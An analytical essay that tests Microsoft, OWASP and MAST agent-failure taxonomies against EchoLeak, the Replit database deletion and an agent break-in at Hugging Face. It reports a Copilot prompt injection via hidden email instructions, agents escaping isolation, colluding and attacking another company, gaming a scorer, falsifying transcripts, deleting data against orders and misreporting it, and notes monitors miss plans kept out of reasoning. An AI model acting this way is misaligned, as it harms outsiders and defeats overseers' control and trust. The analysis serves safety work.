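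MAST is more independent, though not completely separate. Its team tested the finished taxonomy on Magentic-One, a multi-agent system that Microsoft's 2025 paper lists as related work. Adam Fourney, first author of the Magentic-One paper, is also an author of Microsoft's taxonomy. But the MAST categories came from traces of five other systems, which the annotators read without a preset list of failures. Where MAST partly agrees with the security lists, as it does on agents that drift from their goals, the shared symptom has two largely separate sources of support.

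## What the taxonomies leave out, tested on three incidents

Comparing the taxonomies with each other can't reveal a failure that all of them miss, so this section tries to label three real incidents from 2025 and 2026. These incidents are a useful test because they differ in who caused the trouble: an outsider in EchoLeak, a single agent that no one had attacked at Replit, and a large group of agents that became the intruders at Hugging Face.

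### The incidents

In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the company's mail and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send confidential material out of the company, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the disclosure and knew of no customers affected by it.

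In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using it to build an application. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes. The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Most of what is known comes from Lemkin's posts and from the agent's explanations, which are weak evidence of why it acted.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests measured how well agents could exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards in its public products. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. The agents got around both restrictions and began communicating through an improvised message board.

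About 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

Each task required an agent to break into a program and retrieve a code as proof. Some tasks were impossible because of errors in the test, and within hours the agents had found a way to work out the codes without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any code they had obtained improperly. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents spent days on this problem, but OpenAI's version of the scorer made no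 such check.

The numbers are better supported than the motive. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. This was too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI also chose the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report.

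### The closest labels

For each incident, the table gives the entry whose definition fits best in the current version of each list. Another reader might choose differently in a few rows.

| Incident | Taxonomy | Closest entry | What the label loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft | Indirect prompt injection | Very little |
| EchoLeak | OWASP Top 10 | ASI01 goal hijack | Very little |
| EchoLeak | MAST | 2.3 task derailment | The attacker and the leak |
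| Replit | Microsoft | Excessive agency | The disobedience and the false reports |
| Replit | OWASP Top 10 | ASI10 rogue agents | Whether the deletion was an ordinary mistake |
| Replit | MAST | 1.1 disobey task specification | The size of the damage and the false reports |
| Hugging Face | Microsoft | Insufficient isolation | The cheating and the agents' cooperation |
| Hugging Face | OWASP Top 10 | ASI10 rogue agents | The cheating |
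| Hugging Face | MAST | 1.1 disobey task specification; 2.3 task derailment | The break-in and the agents' cooperation |

EchoLeak fits easily into the security taxonomies, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it as their example of goal hijack. MAST fits it poorly, but MAST is designed for teams of agents that nobody is attacking, and Copilot was a single assistant under attack. The other two incidents are harder to label with any of the taxonomies.

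### Microsoft: misalignment without an attacker

Bryan and colleagues define excessive agency as the result of giving an agent "insufficient scoping and direction". The Replit agent lacked limits on what it could do, but Lemkin had given it clear direction by telling it to change nothing. Misinterpretation of instructions would fit only if the agent had misunderstood him, and nothing in his account establishes that. In the Microsoft scenario that looks most similar, an agent empties a database to make room for new entries. That scenario belongs to yet another failure mode, and its agent, unlike Replit's, was following orders.

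At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents reached systems outside their intended scope, which is how Microsoft describes insufficient isolation. But in Microsoft's scenario for that failure mode, an attacker writes a prompt that makes the agent reach those systems, while OpenAI's agents did so without such a prompt.

The incident also fits Microsoft's definitions poorly because of who was harmed. Microsoft defines security failures as losses to the agentic system itself, but much of the damage was to another company, Hugging Face. Only the damage to OpenAI's own research systems clearly qualifies. The rest could count as a safety failure because it harmed people outside the system, although Hugging Face's staff would surely call it a security breach.

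OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to misalignment. Microsoft lists misalignment only as an effect of failure modes that an attacker causes. Developers who work through Microsoft's list will therefore ask whether someone could hijack their agents, but may overlook that the agents could start cheating by themselves.

The 2026 revision hasn't closed this gap. None of the seven modes Microsoft announced describes an agent that misbehaves without an attacker. The closest are goal hijacking, which begins with hostile instructions, and inter-agent trust escalation, which begins with a compromised agent. None of the seven covers an agent that fails to check its work, either.

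A list of failure modes could reasonably omit misalignment, because the term is so broad that it gives a developer little help in deciding what to fix. But the list would then need to include the narrower failures that lead to misalignment when nobody is attacking the system, and the July incident provides several candidates.

### OWASP: ordinary mistakes and rogue agents

Suppose the Replit agent had confused the production database with a test copy, deleted it, and reported the mistake at once. It would be odd to call that agent rogue. OWASP's entry on tool misuse (ASI02) might cover the deletion, because the agent used a legitimate tool harmfully, but OWASP's example for that entry involves an attacker who writes an input to deceive the agent.

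None of the ten entries would fit the mistake if it involved no tool and didn't spread to other agents. The entries also don't cover bias, such as the bias of Microsoft's scheduling agent.

Rogue agents (ASI10) is therefore the only entry that clearly applies to misconduct an agent starts by itself, and it has to cover very different cases. It fits the Hugging Face attack fairly well, since Sotiropoulos includes collusion in his definition, but it also applies to a single coding agent that deleted one customer's data. Replit could have prevented the deletion by denying its agent write access to production data, while OpenAI needed stronger isolation, closer monitoring and a test without impossible tasks.

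OWASP's longer threat catalogue is better than its Top 10 on this point because it lists misaligned and deceptive behaviour (T7) separately from rogue agents (T13).

### MAST: runs that succeed harmfully

While investigating the July attack, OpenAI found an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package. The agent discovered a way to access the original. It considered in its written reasoning whether this was allowed, then copied the original into its submission and received a high reward.

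Cemri and colleagues define a failure as a run that doesn't achieve its intended objectives. If the objective is to produce a working package, this run succeeded. An annotator using MAST could still mark it as disobeying the task specification if the instructions ruled out copying, because the team's software lists failure modes separately from task completion. But MAST has no label for harm to someone outside the task, so a run that met every instruction and leaked a customer's data could be recorded as having no failures.

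Another difficulty is that Cemri and colleagues describe a multi-agent system as a collection of agents "designed to interact", but OpenAI had designed its agents not to. An annotator reading one transcript would expect the agent to be working alone, and would first have to notice that it was part of a group.

MAST also treats cooperation as desirable, which it usually is. It lists not sharing information and not asking for clarification as failures. On the message board, agents shared discoveries, divided up the work and asked each other for help, and this cooperation made the attack possible.

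Some agents read about the break-in, called it unethical in their reasoning and refused to take part. Under a literal reading of MAST, such a refusal could count as ignoring another agent's input (mode 2.5). Recognising an impossible task and stopping might also count as premature termination (mode 3.1), because the agent stopped before meeting the objective. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop safely when a task is broken. A developer who judged this training by counting MAST failures could mistake an improvement for a rise in failures.

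### Gaming of tests

OpenAI names four patterns behind the incident, which amount to a small taxonomy drawn from one case. The table compares them with the three lists.

| OpenAI's pattern | Microsoft | OWASP Top 10 | MAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | No entry | ASI10, read broadly | No entry |
| Persistence on seemingly impossible tasks | No entry | No entry | 1.5 unaware of termination conditions |
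| Unauthorised communication | Insufficient isolation, in part | ASI10, read broadly | No entry |
| Adopting goals from other agents | Goal hijacking, if an attacker starts it | ASI01, if an attacker starts it | 2.3 task derailment |

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that the task's designers didn't intend. Researchers have known about it for at least a decade. In a well-known early case, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

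The test gave the July agents a strong reason to cheat. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. This suggests that better tests would have prevented much of the cheating, although some agents might still have cheated on tasks that were merely difficult.

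A newer taxonomy, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), does include the problem. It lists "specification gaming" as an alignment failure, gives the example of an agent that marks a task as complete without solving it, and treats misinterpreted instructions as a separate failure. The distinction is useful because the two failures need different fixes. Clearer instructions may help an agent that misunderstood, but an agent that is gaming the score may already understand what its user wanted.

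Threat modellers could easily overlook test gaming because they start from a diagram of the product, which usually leaves out the test used to evaluate it. MAST has a different weakness, since its annotators rely on transcripts, which may be false. OpenAI's agents researched ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were false in places, though all the falsification it saw was small in scale.

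The agents were trying to fool a model they expected to read and judge their transcripts. MAST's automatic annotator is also a model that reads and judges transcripts. There is no evidence that the older models in the MAST data tried to fool a judge, but anyone who repeats the study with current models should keep a tool-call record that the agents can't alter and check some of the transcripts against it.

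### Deception by the agent

Both the Replit agent and OpenAI's agents gave false accounts of what they had done, but the evidence of intent is much stronger for OpenAI's agents, which wrote in their reasoning about hiding how they had obtained the codes. The Replit agent's false statement about restoring the data could have been a lie or another error.

None of Microsoft's failure modes covers an agent that deceives its user about its actions. The user impersonation mode concerns only whether people know they are dealing with an AI. Microsoft's advice to base approval requests on the agent's tool calls would help whether the agent misdescribed its actions deliberately or by mistake.

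MAST's closest mode to deception is a mismatch between reasoning and action (2.6), but a deceptive agent's reasoning and actions may match. For example, it can reason that it should hide a file deletion and then do so. To catch this, an annotator would have to compare what the agent told the user with its tool calls.

Syed and colleagues separate two kinds of deception. In "post-hoc rationalisation", the reasons an agent gives aren't the ones that produced its answer. In "deceptive alignment", a model only appears to share its developers' goals. They consider deceptive alignment largely theoretical at present. The July incident doesn't settle whether they are right, because agents that falsify records to pass a test are deceiving someone but may be aiming only for a high score on that test.

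Reading the agents' reasoning seems to be a promising way to catch this. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it wasn't running such monitors on these tests. The estimate may be somewhat optimistic because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. This kind of monitoring would also be less useful against agents that kept their plans out of their written reasoning.

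### Collusion and agents with different owners

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classify failures between agents by what the agents want and whether they ought to cooperate:

- Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goals but still fail to work together.
- Conflict occurs when agents have different goals and fail to cooperate even though cooperation would be better.
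- Collusion occurs when agents cooperate and other people would be better off if they didn't.

MAST mostly covers miscoordination, as in the failed AppWorld login, where both agents were trying to log in. The Hugging Face attack was largely collusion, with some miscoordination, as when one group's activity blocked another group's work and the first group ignored requests to pause.

The agents also influenced one another in a way that the usual security advice doesn't address. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authorisation. Another agent, which had no right to authorise anything, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Signed messages, which Microsoft and OWASP recommend between agents, would have confirmed only that the message came from another agent, not whether that agent had the authority to give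 permission.

All these agents belonged to OpenAI, which could read their transcripts and stop them. The problem is harder when agents have different owners. Suppose two companies each instruct their email assistant to answer every message politely. The assistants then thank each other for every reply until someone notices. Neither has broken its instructions, and a company that looked only at its own traces would see a series of courteous replies.

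Both owners in that example would like the exchange to stop, but the owners of colluding agents may not. Hammond and colleagues discuss petrol stations in Germany, where economists found that margins rose after stations apparently adopted pricing software. In areas with only two stations, the increase appeared only when both had adopted it. The economists inferred adoption from how prices moved, so the evidence is indirect. If competing agents did learn to keep prices high, they would be working as their owners hoped, and customers would pay more.

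The three lists are poorly suited to such cases because they help developers repair systems they control. Bryan and colleagues mention "distributive" systems, in which agents from several separate systems work towards one objective, but none of their failure modes concerns agents whose owners want different things. The closest, harms of allocation, is about one agent dividing something among several users. OWASP mentions collusion only as one of the things a rogue agent might do, and price-fixing agents wouldn't be rogue from their owners' point of view.

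Chen and colleagues include collusion in "multi-agent delegation abuse", which they define as one agent manipulating another. But agents can raise prices together without manipulating each other or even exchanging messages.

Studying these failures from traces would require records from every owner involved, which companies may be unwilling to share. Cemri and colleagues found that Manus, a closed commercial agent, completed 60% of their programming tasks, but they left it out of the main dataset because they couldn't get full traces even for this one product.

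### Warnings that people missed

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the security team rebuilt the affected service after an outage and erased the board, though the team's leaders didn't understand what it was. The tests resumed, and the agents soon had a new board.

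None of the three lists has an entry for an operator who receives a warning and doesn't act on it. Microsoft's failure mode on transparency concerns missing records, whereas OpenAI had records and an alert. Chen and colleagues' "governance failure" class comes closer, since it includes missing incident response. It is arguably a different kind of category because it describes a company and not its agents, but it would have been more useful than most of the labels in the table to a developer who wanted to stop the attack early. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the relevant activity after the most severe alerts if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

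### Missing figures for severity and frequency

The expected harm from a failure depends on how often it happens and how severe it is. MAST provides only frequencies, and only for its own sample. Microsoft describes in words how often its red team exploited some failures, but it gives no figures for frequency or severity, and neither does OWASP for its agentic lists.

Failure frequencies can mislead because they leave out severity. Suppose that in 10,000 runs an agent needlessly repeats a step 1,500 times, at ten cents each, and once deletes a database that costs $50,000 to restore. Repetition is 1,500 times as common but costs only $150 in total. MAST gives each failure equal weight. If the agent had been told not to make changes, MAST would give the deletion the same label as ChatDev's use of a fixed word list in a word game, because both disobey the task specification.

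Syed and colleagues rate the severity of twelve example failures by how far the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, how freely the agent was acting, and how easily someone could notice the failure in time. They rate five as critical and seven as high. Because none is rated lower, the ratings give developers little help in deciding which failures to leave until later. Syed and colleagues describe the ratings as illustrative judgments that nobody has validated.

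Those four criteria also give mixed results when applied to the incidents. The Replit deletion affected one customer, who noticed quickly and recovered the data. EchoLeak could have affected many companies, which might not have noticed and couldn't have taken back what leaked, but it has no known victims. Which is more severe depends on whether the rating is for actual or potential harm.

A single severity score for each entry might therefore do more harm than good. Microsoft rated EchoLeak as critical, but another indirect prompt injection might only make an assistant write a silly reply. Publishers could instead give a severity range for each entry, with an incident at each end and the conditions that made one worse.

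It is also hard to estimate how often such attacks happen. About 58% of the agents that used the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, but METR reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the share of all agents was a few percent at most. The 700 agents that joined also weren't independent cases, so for estimating frequency they are closer to one event than to 700. One agent coordinated much of the work, and nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received assignments that traced back to it.

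The rate also depends heavily on the system around the model. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, its models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. A published rate would be useful only with a description of the tasks, permissions and safeguards behind it.

### What a short list can reasonably omit

One could object that nobody promised a complete list. OWASP limited its list to ten entries, and Cemri and colleagues don't claim to cover every failure. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) calls the taxonomy "a first iteration", and Microsoft now describes it as "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist".

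Several of these omissions are defensible. A ten-item security list can leave out bias and ordinary mistakes if its readers know they need another list for those. MAST can leave out attacks because its traces contained none. Price collusion between companies is perhaps more a matter for competition authorities than for the engineers who use these lists. It would also be unfair to criticise anyone for failing to predict the Hugging Face attack, which happened five weeks after Microsoft announced its revision and seven months after OWASP published its Top 10.

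The defence is weaker for Microsoft's omission of reward hacking. Microsoft's taxonomy is long enough to cover romantic attachments to agents and the loss of a company's ability to do its own accounts, and researchers had been describing reward hacking for years before the first version. In June 2026 Microsoft expected the list to grow as agents gained longer memories, created other agents and acted in the physical world, but it didn't mention reward hacking.

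The missing figures are a bigger problem in a shorter list. By calling its ten risks the most critical, OWASP implies that the others matter less, and readers can't check that without some evidence of severity or frequency. OWASP's newer list for language-model applications uses incident data, so at least some of that evidence can be collected.

Some of the problems are unclear definitions rather than omissions. OWASP could keep its ten entries and state whether an agent can be rogue without an attacker. Adding a sentence to each of two MAST definitions could keep annotators from counting a justified refusal or a safe stop as a failure.
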